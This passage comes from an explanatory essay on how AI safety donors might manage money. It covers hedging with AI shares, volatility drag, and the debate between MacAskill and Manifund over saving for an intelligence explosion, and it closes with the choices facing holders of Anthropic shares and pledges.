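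The result is also sensitive to the assumption that a dollar's usefulness rises in proportion to AI progress. Dickens compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. If there is time for only a few draws, an extra one matters more, because nobody else is likely to draw the same idea later. But Dickens also tried a version in which faster AI progress matters only because it gives the donor's fund less time to grow, and there hedging lost with every reasonable set of inputs, though sometimes narrowly.

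Despite the model's detail, Dickens was only 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move their next dollar into a hedge. The data on AI shares end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when AI contributed little to the profits of companies such as Google. The correlation could be much higher today. The old data weaken the case against hedging more than the model's other faults do, because a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would change the answer for two of the four rows in the table.

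### Volatility drag

A share that rises by 50% one year and falls by 50% the next has an average yearly return of zero, but its owner has lost a quarter of their money. Investors call this loss volatility drag. For moderate returns,

long-run growth ≈ average return − ½ × volatility²

Suppose the stock market has a volatility of 15% and grows by 5% a year in the long run. Its average return is then about 6.1%. AI shares with the same average return and a volatility of 30% grow by only 6.1 − 4.5, or 1.6%. Over ten years, $100 typically becomes $163 in the market and $117 in AI shares. The average outcome is about $181 for both, because a few very large gains pull up the average for AI shares.

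A small donor in a large field can still judge by the average outcome, but the drag is a loss for a large donor with η at 1. It can also affect small donors, because if the field's biggest donors also hold AI shares, everyone is short of money in the same years.

One user of the Effective Altruism Forum built a spreadsheet that assumes that if AI arrives soon, AI shares will return 20% a year for ten years and money will do ten times as much good. With η at 1, holding AI shares was as good as earning an extra 2% a year. Another user allowed for volatility drag by cutting the shares' overall return from 4.7% to 1.3%, which turned the gain into a loss of 1.1%. But the assumption about how useful money will be matters far more than the drag. If money did a hundred times as much good when AI arrived soon, hedging was worth an extra 24% a year even with the drag included.

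At 30% volatility, Dickens's leveraged portfolio loses 4.5 percentage points a year to volatility drag, the same as AI shares at that volatility. A diversified portfolio leveraged this way would have fallen by about 85% in the Great Depression and 70% in 2008, and a donor who gave up at the bottom would not have earned the 12% return.

### Whether AI shares rise when the danger does

The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, fell by 5.5% on November 5, 2026, two days after the US midterm elections. Nvidia lost 9% and its rival AMD 17%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nam (2026) reported in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that investors feared a crackdown on AI by Congress and the states.

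If the crackdown makes AI safer, the hedge has worked as it should, because the donor lost money when the danger went down. But the danger may not have gone down much. AI systems were as capable on Thursday as on Tuesday, and a developer refused by one town may build its data center in another. Money could even have become more useful that week, since funding research on AI regulation does the most good when legislators are about to write some, and that was when the AI fund lost value.

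*AI stocks could crash*, a forum post on what a crash would do to the AI safety field, makes a similar point. If shares fall because AI is further off than people thought, the field can manage with less money. But shares could also crash without much change in timelines. They have been volatile enough for this to happen. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in July 2026.

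AI shares could also fall as the danger from AI grows. A serious AI accident would show that the technology was more dangerous than people had thought, and would probably bring the lawsuits and regulation that investors fear. In Chen's model, AI shares fall as extinction becomes more likely. With a 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough, they cost 26.5 times their dividends if a breakthrough can't cause extinction and 20.5 times if it has a 20% chance of doing so. News that raised the risk from zero to 20% would therefore cut their price by almost a quarter, just when a donor trying to prevent extinction would most want the money.

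The hedge is also expensive in that model, because households have already bid up AI shares to insure themselves against a different problem from the donor's. Until a breakthrough comes, AI shares return about 5.8% a year and other shares about 9.7%, so a donor who holds AI shares instead gives up almost four percentage points a year.

Chow and colleagues argued in their appendix that even AI that turns out safe might not help shareholders, because it could raise discount rates as well as profits. If AI tripled a company's steady profits but raised the discount rate from 4% to 15%, its shares would lose a fifth of their value. A donor can offset much of this effect by buying AI shares and selling the rest of the market short. The donor would then be betting that AI companies will do better than others, and for the average industry in Dickens's data, such a bet had almost no connection with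 revenue.

AI shares still have some use as a hedge. If AI becomes dangerous soon, the most likely reason is that it has become much more capable, and companies that sell capable AI or the chips it runs on should profit from that for a while. But share prices reflect expected profits, so they track danger only as long as danger and profits have the same cause.

### Whether late money still buys safety

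Even if AI shares always rose with danger, the money would still have to be useful when it arrived. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* argues that donors should look for assets that rise when a dollar does more good, whether or not the world is then in a worse state. A dollar often does more good when the world is worse off, but a donor may find that it does the most good in hopeful scenarios, where governments are willing to act and researchers know what to try. Investing for those scenarios is no longer a hedge, since it makes good outcomes better and bad ones slightly worse, but it still raises the average outcome.

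Hillebrandt suggested that money might become more useful as danger grows, then less useful. A little more warming makes climate work more valuable, but beyond some point it is too late. AI could pass that point quickly. Dickens considered a case where safety depends on finishing a certain amount of research in time. Faster AI progress would then make extra money more valuable if researchers were going to barely meet or narrowly miss the deadline, but worthless if they had no chance of meeting it.

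*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 call for faster giving, argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. Its main example is politics. Candidates are choosing their positions on AI now, and money that arrives later can't change those positions. If most of the best opportunities are like that, even a large gain on AI shares comes too late. The argument is weaker for research that needs access to advanced AI systems, since nobody can do it until those systems exist.

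In the two-world example, suppose that safety work is five times as valuable in the fast world, but the donor can spend only half the money before it is too late. Suppose also that other donors, many of whom already have their wealth in AI companies, double their spending in that world. If η is 1, their extra spending halves the good done by another dollar. Then v is 5 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25, just above the threshold of 1.14. If other donors triple their spending instead, v is 0.83 and the ordinary fund is better.

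A donor whose estimate is below the threshold may need to do more than avoid AI funds. An ordinary index fund already holds a lot of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so anyone who thinks money will matter more if AI develops slowly should own less of these companies than the index does.

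## MacAskill's proposal to save for the intelligence explosion, and the reply

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks that money spent late could do far more good than money spent early. In July 2026, he discussed the idea with Tom Davidson in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, the research group where they both work. MacAskill argued that large donors should invest now and spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, once AI is speeding up its own development. In a draft, he suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform that channels donations to charitable projects, saw the draft and disagreed. Its reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published in August, puts the figure at 30–50%.

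A donor who has set aside $10 billion would give about $150 million a year until then under MacAskill's figure, and $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion a year under Manifund's. Because of the payout rule for American foundations, a donor following MacAskill's schedule would have to keep most of the money outside a foundation.

### Why MacAskill would wait

MacAskill expects a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously to earn very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the money invested, because the market doesn't seem to be pricing in what AI will do.

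Each dollar would also buy more. Charities find it hard to grow quickly today because they have to hire people. If AI systems can fully replace human workers, a charity could use as many researchers as it can pay for. Suppose a human researcher costs $200,000 a year and an AI system does the same work for $2,000. A donor with $10 million can pay for 50 human researchers for a year. If the money first grows tenfold, it will buy as much AI work as 50,000 human researchers would do in a year.

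MacAskill and Davidson discuss using such AI researchers for work that would make the transition safer, including defenses against biological attack, information security, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems). They also mention neglected subjects that people can study by reasoning alone, such as population ethics and social choice theory (the study of how groups should make decisions).

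Some of the best purchases might be available only briefly. When AI makes thinking cheap, other prices will shift, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions could find what the episode's summary calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". MacAskill and Davidson also discuss why patents would stop making sense. A patent rewards an inventor's expensive work with a temporary monopoly, and AI could make that work cheap. A donor who acted early might pay for AI systems to design new drugs, then publish the designs for anyone to use.

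MacAskill sees reason to save money until after advanced AI arrives, because some valuable uses for it will exist only then. Many others who expect advanced AI soon treat its arrival as a deadline for spending their money. For example, only a small elite might have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, and donors could pay to give everyone else access. In October MacAskill and a colleague, Mia Taylor, returned to the subject in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), which also discusses how donors might spend money after superintelligence arrives.

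### Whether investors have left a tenfold return on the table

An investment must return 58% a year to grow tenfold in five years, and 151% a year to grow a hundredfold. A $4 trillion company that grew tenfold would be worth $40 trillion, or 8% of the $500 trillion that the critic of the interest-rate bet gave as a low estimate of the world's assets. If it grew a hundredfold, it would be worth 80% of that total. Gains that large are easier to imagine for smaller companies, or in a much richer world.

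Investors may also have allowed for a boom already. Suppose that an AI share will either rise tenfold over five years or lose half its value, and that investors want an average gain of about 45% over that period, or a little under 8% a year. They will pay today's price if they give the tenfold rise a 10% chance, because 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. A donor who puts the chance at 30% expects to end up with 3.35 times the original investment on average, but still faces a 70% chance of losing half of it. So MacAskill's claim could be true even if investors have allowed for a boom, because they may have given it too low a probability.

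A reader of Manifund's reply objected more bluntly that if outsized returns were that easy to get, everyone who could do what MacAskill suggests should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund answered that donors don't need a clever strategy, since obvious investments such as Anthropic, Nvidia and the AI fund Situational Awareness had done very well over the previous couple of years. The reader owned similar investments but thought it was a mistake to treat their future returns as known.

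Situational Awareness had just lost most of its value. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the fund in July 2024. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that it gained more than 1,000% before July 2026. Then chip shares fell, and the fund, which had reportedly used leverage of up to 400%, had to sell its leveraged share holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. Its assets dropped from $45 billion to around $10 billion. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, investors lost 65% after fees over the quarter. By August the fund was investing again, with a $400 million bet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*.

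If the fund was up elevenfold when the quarter began, someone who invested at the fund's start still had about $3.85 for each dollar invested when the quarter ended, while someone who joined at the end of June had 35 cents. A donor who didn't borrow would have avoided the forced sale, but borrowing probably also produced much of the elevenfold gain. With $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 20% rise or fall in the shares means an 80% gain or loss for investors. The fund's best years are therefore poor evidence of what a donor would earn from AI shares without borrowing.

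### Where the 5% comes from

MacAskill does want donors to fund the good opportunities that exist now, and estimates these at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year" (quoted by Manifund). Several donors with $10 billion each would soon run out of such projects but someone with $1 million wouldn't, which is probably why MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. The 5% is advice for people who have more money than today's best projects can absorb.

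MacAskill and Davidson also discussed several reasons why waiting might fail. New donors might crowd out the old ones. A richer world might offer worse opportunities, and spending too much too quickly could attract grifters or distort a field. Donors' values might also drift while they save. To prevent this, a donor could irrevocably hand the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution, but a donor who later decided that waiting was a mistake couldn't take the money back. In the October episode, MacAskill and Taylor argued that philanthropists should consider handing much of their giving to others.

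MacAskill's most serious worry is that donors may learn to give well on a large scale only through real-world experience, one round of grants at a time. Suppose each round takes a year to show results. A donor who starts now gets three rounds before 2030, while one who waits for a year-long intelligence explosion gets one. Hiring more AI researchers wouldn't give the second donor more rounds, because each grant would still need a year to show results.

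### A billion dollars now or ten billion later

Manifund's main objection is that other donors hold AI assets too. Many people with wealth tied up in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies have committed to giving but haven't started. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

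Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the total. If the donor waits, the $1 billion may grow to $10 billion. But Manifund expects new donors, whose money is now all in AI shares, to bring another $100 billion a year. That money would also grow tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share would fall from 50% to about 1%.

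The size of the return makes no difference to this result. If every AI investment is multiplied by R, the donor's later share is

(R × $1 billion) / (R × $1 billion + R × $100 billion)

R cancels out, so the donor provides about 1% of the total whether AI shares rise tenfold, rise a hundredfold or stay where they are. The donor's percentage falls only because so many other people start giving. A donor who waited in cash would do worse, providing 0.1% of the total. Manifund's example is therefore a reason both to give sooner and to keep any remaining savings in AI shares.

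The argument depends on whether impact is proportional to share. That assumption is close to setting η, the measure of diminishing returns, at 1. For other values of η, the table adds up the good done by every dollar of the gift, with other donors spending $1 billion a year now and $1 trillion a year later.

| η | Good done by waiting, if giving now does 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.35 | 1.0 |
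| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.014 |

Waiting is better only if η is below about 0.35. One writer on AI safety funding guesses that doubling the field's spending would halve the value of another dollar, which implies an η of 1. But that guess is about a field that spends roughly $1 billion a year, and it may not hold if spending is a thousand times larger.

A donor's share matters most when donors compete for the same thing. AI safety funders all want to hire from a small pool of researchers, so extra money partly just raises salaries. The absolute amount matters more when a project has a fixed price. If a vaccine factory costs $5 billion, a donor needs that much to build it, whatever other people spend on other projects. AI labour could make research more like the factory, because donors could buy more research without hiring staff away from one another. η would then be lower during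 the explosion than it is now. It would probably still be above zero, because researchers answer the most useful questions first.

The donor's spending should also be compared only with what other people spend on the same cause. If 1% of the $1 trillion goes to that cause, other people spend $10 billion on it, and the donor's $10 billion is again half of the total. That could easily happen in population ethics, but it is less likely in AI safety, which many people who made their money in AI want to support.

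In global health, the cost of saving a life is a rough measure of crowding. Shqipmedia's *Bumi i IA-së në Silicon Valley po ndryshon filantropinë amerikane* (2026), an Albanian version of an Economist article, reports that the marginal cost of saving a child from disease or hunger is about $5,000 and may rise in the coming years. A donor whose money grew tenfold would save more lives by waiting, as long as the cost stayed below $50,000.

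The new money may also arrive more slowly than Manifund expects. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a participant points out that during two earlier waves of new fortunes, the wealthy kept giving away only about 1% to 1.5% a year, while the essay under discussion assumes about 10%. If Manifund's $100 billion depends on a similar assumption, the figure could be $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The donor's share would then fall to 6–9%, and with η at 1, waiting would still do only about a tenth as much good as giving now. The same participant thinks the forecasts could also be far too low.

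Waiting also becomes less attractive as more donors do it. If every large donor took MacAskill's advice, hardly anyone would fund today's projects, and a lot of money would arrive at once a few years later. A donor who gave now instead would face little competition for the best opportunities. In Trammell's models, patient donors gain because other donors spend their money first, but many of the new AI donors have yet to start spending.

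### Grants that prepare for later money

Besides making ordinary grants or investing to give later, MacAskill says, donors can spend now on whatever would let them "give more and more effectively, faster" at the crucial time. MacAskill thinks this preparation will often look like the best option. Manifund partly agrees but sees little difference between preparation and ordinary grants, because almost any grant to a new organization gives it time to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and gain legitimacy with outsiders.

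How much preparation is worth paying for? Suppose a donor spends a share s of the fund now, and this makes every later dollar do a fraction g more good. If the good done is otherwise proportional to the money spent, the preparation pays for itself when

(1 − s)(1 + g) > 1, or g > s/(1 − s)

The investment return again doesn't affect the comparison, because preparation improves every later dollar, including those from investment gains. Spending 5% of the fund is worthwhile if it makes later giving at least 5.3% more effective. Spending 30% requires a 43% improvement, and spending 50% requires a 100% improvement. The real requirement is lower, because early grants also do good immediately and diminishing returns make a smaller later fund less of a loss. If early grants did nothing except prepare, Manifund's range would be hard to defend.

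Preparation becomes much more attractive if it also helps other donors. In Manifund's example, giving $1 billion now means having $10 billion less later. If the early gift makes the other donors' $1 trillion even 1% more effective, it makes up for that loss within a year. A large influx of new money therefore weakens the case for saving and strengthens the case for building organizations that can use the money well.

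Donors also need practice. Manifund wants them to give now, evaluate the results and adjust, and doubts that anyone can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones and do it well. It cites the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as someone who has made that jump. Practice matters for MacAskill's bargains because they go to whoever moves fastest. A donor who has spent years holding shares, with few staff and little experience of making grants, may be slower than the large institutions they hope to beat.

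Some projects take a long time even with unlimited researchers. Commenting on Manifund's reply, which Carol N (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denkenberger gave the examples of growing plants in nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger wants this work done long before AGI arrives, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to that time.

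Manifund also thinks MacAskill's estimate of what donors can usefully spend now is too low. Its main example is American politics, where it expected people to spend $20 billion on the 2026 election and probably more in 2028. Having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion could be extremely valuable. The $20 billion is evidence that campaigns can absorb money, but it doesn't show that another dollar changes who wins, and a $1 billion gift would be only about 5% of that total. American law also bars charities from supporting candidates, so only donors who haven't yet put their money into a foundation can use it this way.

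### Whether people will still direct the money

Manifund quotes MacAskill's suggestion that donors could "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". It replies that waiting for better AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. For alignment research, the suggestion is close to circular. Donors can safely let an AI control their money only if they know it shares their aims, and by then researchers will have solved much of the alignment problem. The objection is weaker for work on disease or poverty. Donors could also use AI to do research while controlling the budget themselves.

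In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expected people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems whose character a few companies determine. If he is right, a donor who waits depends on those companies for both the investment return and the judgment of the AI that spends the money.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI whom Denkenberger quotes in the same forum discussion, thinks money spent late will do very little good, because by then humanity will either have lost or be winning and have plenty of funding. He also objects that investing in AI may bring the danger sooner.

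Carol N traces the disagreement to different views of the future. MacAskill thinks some surviving futures are vastly better than others, so steering toward the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and an average surviving future is 10% as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1% of the value of the best future. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 11% adds 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.8%, which is eight times as much. Donors who accept numbers like these want to have money when people make the decisions that shape the long-run future, while donors who expect most surviving futures to be good should spend on survival first, before the explosion.

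Even on MacAskill's view, the saved money could come too late. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that an intelligence explosion would force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and that people couldn't always leave these problems to future AI systems. If some of the most important decisions come early, a donor who is still waiting for the shares to rise will miss the chance to influence them.

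### When a tenfold return would be worth the wait

A donor can put these disagreements into one calculation. Take the share that either rises tenfold or loses half its value, and give the rise a 30% chance. Suppose that if the boom comes, there is a 70% chance that donors still control their money and have time to use it. If it doesn't come, a dollar does as much good as it does today. Write k for the good a usable dollar does in the boom, compared with a dollar today. Waiting is better when

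0.3 × 10 × 0.7 × k + 0.7 × 0.5 > 1

so k has to be above 0.31. A donor who accepts the investors' 10% chance of a boom needs k to be above 0.79. Waiting can therefore make sense even for someone who thinks the market has priced AI correctly, as long as a dollar keeps most of its usefulness in the boom.

In Manifund's example, total spending rises about 500-fold, from $2 billion to $1 trillion. With η at 1, that alone cuts k to 0.002. AI labour would have to make each dollar about 155 times as productive to bring k back up to 0.31, which is more than the hundredfold fall in the price of research in the earlier illustration. But if spending on the donor's own cause rises only tenfold, AI labour has to make each dollar just over three times as productive, which is much easier to believe. The formula for the best share to spend each year depends just as heavily on η. At a return of 58% and a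 δ of 5%, the share ranges from zero to 23%.

The case for saving is also weaker if AI labour is expensive. AI companies can earn enough to justify a tenfold rise in their shares by selling an enormous amount of cheap labour, which would give donors more money and let each dollar buy more research. But they could also earn it by selling a limited amount at high prices, because computing power is scarce and every business wants it. Donors would then have ten times the money but would have to outbid those businesses, and a dollar might buy little more research than it does now.

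The tenfold return would also make every other AI shareholder ten times richer. A donor who waits will therefore do the most good by funding a cause that few of those shareholders want to fund, and AI safety is unlikely to be such a cause.

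## Donors who hold Anthropic shares: sell, give or wait

Many of the new AI donors have nearly all their wealth in Anthropic shares, and most of them can't sell yet. When they can, they will have to choose between giving the money away, investing it elsewhere and keeping the shares.

### What the pledges are worth

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (IBTimes UK, 2026) links the pledge to a January essay on the dangers of AI by Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Each founder holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The company has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. About half the staff take part in a donation program in which Anthropic gives up to three shares for each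 one they pledge (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

The value of all this depends on the share price. Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders' pledges came to nearly $80 billion in October, at the last price private investors had paid. On November 18 Anthropic priced its stock market offering at $83 a share, and the first public trade the next day was at $111.50. The shares fell below $83 on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*) and closed that day at $81.91. By December 4 they were 45% above the offer price, or about $120 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

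Canelakes cites an estimate that the company fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. The Associated Press valued the founders' pledges at $112 billion, using the offer price. The table shows both figures at other share prices.

| Date | Share price | Company fund, staff pledges and matching | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83 | $136 billion | $112 billion |
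| November 24 | $82 | $135 billion | $111 billion |
| December 4 | about $120 | $198 billion | $162 billion |

In ten days the total rose by about $115 billion, almost a fifth of what Americans gave to charity in all of 2025. A further rise could have a larger effect, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half. The first addition would come at about $124.50 a share and be worth about $42 billion. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that the shares have already reached $123.20.

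Charities can't spend most of this money yet. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the company has not said when its fund will start paying out. Most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days after the offering, until mid-May 2027, to sell. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before spring either, according to Pollard's Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The founders may have to wait a full year for some of theirs. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), but that was only 1.4% of their holding.

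The donors also couldn't all sell at once at today's price. The pledges cover about 3 billion shares, but Anthropic (2026) put the whole offering, the largest in US history, at 1.127 billion.

### One donor with one share

Suppose a donor has $10 million, all of it in one company's shares, and is free to sell. Over the next two years the shares will either double or fall by 60%, with equal chances. A diversified fund will grow by 10% over the same period. (A real fund could also fall, but by much less than a single share might.)

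| Choice | If the shares double | If they fall by 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give now | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Sell, invest in the fund and give later | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Hold the shares and give later | $20 million | $4 million | $12 million |

Holding gives the highest average, but whether it does the most good depends on η, the measure of diminishing returns. The next table is for a donor who pays for most of a cause. The middle column gives the certain sum that would do as much good as holding all the shares. The last column gives the best percentage of the $10 million to keep in the shares, with the rest in the fund.

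| η | Certain sum as good as holding | Best percentage to leave in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.0 million | 100% |
| 0.5 | $10.5 million | 35% |
| 0.8 | $9.5 million | 22% |
| 1 | $8.9 million | 17% |
| 1.5 | $7.6 million | 12% |

Holding everything beats selling everything only if η is below about a third. If η is 1, the donor would need to be 63% sure of the doubling for holding everything to be better, compared with 44% if η is 0.

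A donor who sells doesn't have to give straight away, and can wait if a dollar will do as much good later. For a small donor, giving now is better than holding the fund if a dollar will do at least 9% less good in two years, perhaps because other donors will have arrived by then.

Nobody knows whether even odds of a doubling are realistic for Anthropic, but the record of similar shares is discouraging. Terrats notes that of the 15 biggest US offerings since 2006, 11 were below their offer price a year later. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a 2026 forum post by a donation adviser, cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926. Most of them returned less than short-term government debt, and the most common result was a total loss. But 4% of the companies accounted for the whole market's net gain, and a donor who sells may be giving up shares in one of those. In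 April, Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares, but so many declined that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. The staff who held on did very well, but that doesn't show that the bet was a good one when they made it.

A donor can also profit from AI without relying on one company. On November 23 the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6% and Anthropic fell by 1.4%. On December 4 Nvidia fell by 8% and Anthropic barely moved. A fund that holds many AI companies would avoid much of the risk specific to Anthropic and still gain from a general boom.

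Tax can change the answer. If the donor's shares cost almost nothing and tax takes 30% of the gain, selling leaves only $7 million to invest, which grows to $7.7 million. Holding the shares and later giving them straight to a charity is then better for every η in the table except 1.5. But American donors can avoid the tax by giving the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable money whose grants the donor recommends. The fund can then sell the shares and invest the full $10 million, though the donor can't take the money back.

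Anthropic's founders don't need to hold on to their shares to keep control, as founders of companies sometimes do. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The share has no economic value, so they could give away all their other shares and keep those votes.

### Many donors with the same share

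An employee who gives $10 million to a cause that receives $1 billion is a small donor. Unless the cause's other donors also own Anthropic shares, the employee seems to belong in the row where η is 0 and to have a good reason to hold all their shares.

Suppose half of the $1 billion is in those shares and the other half is in cash. The cause will have $1.5 billion if the shares double and $700 million if they fall. With η at 1, an extra dollar does two thirds as much good as it does today in the first case and 1.43 times as much in the second. The employee who holds the shares has $20 million in the first case, when an extra dollar does less good, and only $4 million in the second. This table shows the average good each choice does, measured in millions of dollars given today.

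| Part of the cause's money in the same shares | Hold | Sell and invest in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Half | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| All | 10.0 | 16.5 |

Selling becomes the better choice once about 16% of the cause's money is in the shares. No single donor holds enough to put the cause at risk, but together they do, and anyone who sells has money to give when the others have least. Donors who hold AI shares as a hedge would object that money does more good when AI is advancing quickly. But with half of the cause's money in the shares, holding is better only if a dollar does at least about 1.7 times as much good when the shares rise as when they fall, before allowing for the extra funding that a rise brings.

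The forum post *AI stocks could crash* warns that a crash could halve the capital of donors to AI safety organizations, because many of them have wealth that moves with AI shares, and other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall too. The post suggests that a halving of AI share prices might push its forecast of transformative AI back by a couple of years, without much changing how much AI safety work the world needs. Public opinion could make things worse, because people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass. The post advises organizations to have a plan for losing funding, and advocates to avoid making their case depend on how impressive AI will be in the next year or two.

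The post used the price of options on Nvidia's shares to estimate a chance of about 15% that the shares would halve in value within a year. Commenters who used a different measure from the same market got about 5%.

Effective altruism lost one of its largest funders, Sam Bankman-Fried, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having more donors makes a charity only a little safer if they all hold Anthropic shares.

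*Most donors get risk wrong* argues that donors take too much risk by keeping their wealth in a single company's shares, and too little by giving only to charities with the strongest evidence. It recommends that they diversify their wealth and make riskier grants. As a starting point, it suggests putting 70% of donations into well-evidenced charities, 20–30% into funds that back riskier projects and up to 10% directly into new ventures.

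This advice makes sense because grants mostly fail for separate reasons. If each risky grant has a 4% chance of a big success, a donor who makes five of them has an 82% chance of no big success at all. With a hundred grants, that chance falls to about 2%. Spreading money among a hundred donors who own the same share gives no such protection. A commenter asked why donors should keep a safe core of grants at all, when they could put everything into whatever has the highest expected value. The adviser called that defensible, but didn't want to recommend it to people whose circumstances were unknown. (The adviser also runs a fund of the riskier kind and said so in the post.)

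The post also suggests that donors work out how much they can securely promise over two years. A charity that hires staff with one large gift and gets nothing the next year may be worse off than if it had never received it. A donor who can't yet sell their Anthropic shares may be able to securely promise only a small amount.

### Shares that nobody can spend yet

Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, roughly follows a policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Shares can't pay researchers until they are sold, however valuable they may be on paper, and Tallinn has called illiquidity a big constraint on this giving. He has also said that the policy does not work too well if timelines are very short.

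Anthropic's offering has reduced this problem. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance each year that money will stop being useful. Waiting six months then reduces the shares' expected value to the cause by about 11%, and waiting a year reduces it by 20%. The delay may outlast the lock-up, because donor-advised funds don't have to pay out anything in a given year.

Donors with cash can partly make up for the delay by giving more now and leaving Anthropic's shareholders to fund later years. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna founded, seems to be doing some of this. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, expecting much more funding from others, and its chief executive spoke of wanting to spend faster. But if the shares crash before the lock-up ends, the early donors will have spent their reserves and the later money won't come.

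### Whether donors will go easy on the company

Critics also worry that owning the shares distorts donors' judgment. Suppose a donor has $10 million in Anthropic shares, and a proposed law would make AI safer but cut the share price by 30%. The law would cost the donor $3 million in future grants. Even with no thought of personal gain, the donor could oppose it by reasoning that the $3 million would do more for safety than the law would. Similarly, a shareholder who wants to pause AI development could keep putting off saying so until the shares have risen further.

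The bias could spread to people who own no shares. Charities might avoid criticizing the company their donors depend on, and grantmakers might stop recommending groups that campaign for a pause. One forum commenter feared that organizations with this funding would look like a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid seeming to approve of its plans, but also to avoid becoming biased in its favor.

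Anthropic's $40 million donation this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. But a company can support rules it can accept and still resist those that would cost it a lot, so the harder test is whether its shareholders will fund people who want to stop it.

A common response is to hold the shares through a foundation or donor-advised fund, so that the donor can't profit personally. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year for this reason. This removes the personal financial incentive, but in the example above the law would still cost the cause $3 million. Critics point out that people may want a billion dollars to give away as much as they want it for themselves. Charities could also publish how much of their money comes from people with large stakes in AI companies, which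 would at least let others take that into account when judging what the charities say.

Tallinn defends investing by arguing that AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing would not have stopped Anthropic, and that the profits pay for safety work. This is a stronger reason to have bought the shares than to keep them now that anyone can buy them, since a donor who sells has the money and no longer needs the company to do well.

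Selling could still be expensive. *AI stocks could crash* considers a case in which AI companies grow from 5% of the stock market to more than half of it. Someone who owned the whole market would then get at most a tenth of the growth in AI shares. If AI companies already made up a quarter of the market, the same person would get up to half. *AI stocks could crash* expresses unease about the conflict of interest but doubts that it does enough harm to outweigh a tenfold difference in funds. With a twofold difference, the case for selling is much stronger, particularly for a donor whose opinion of Anthropic influences legislators or the public.
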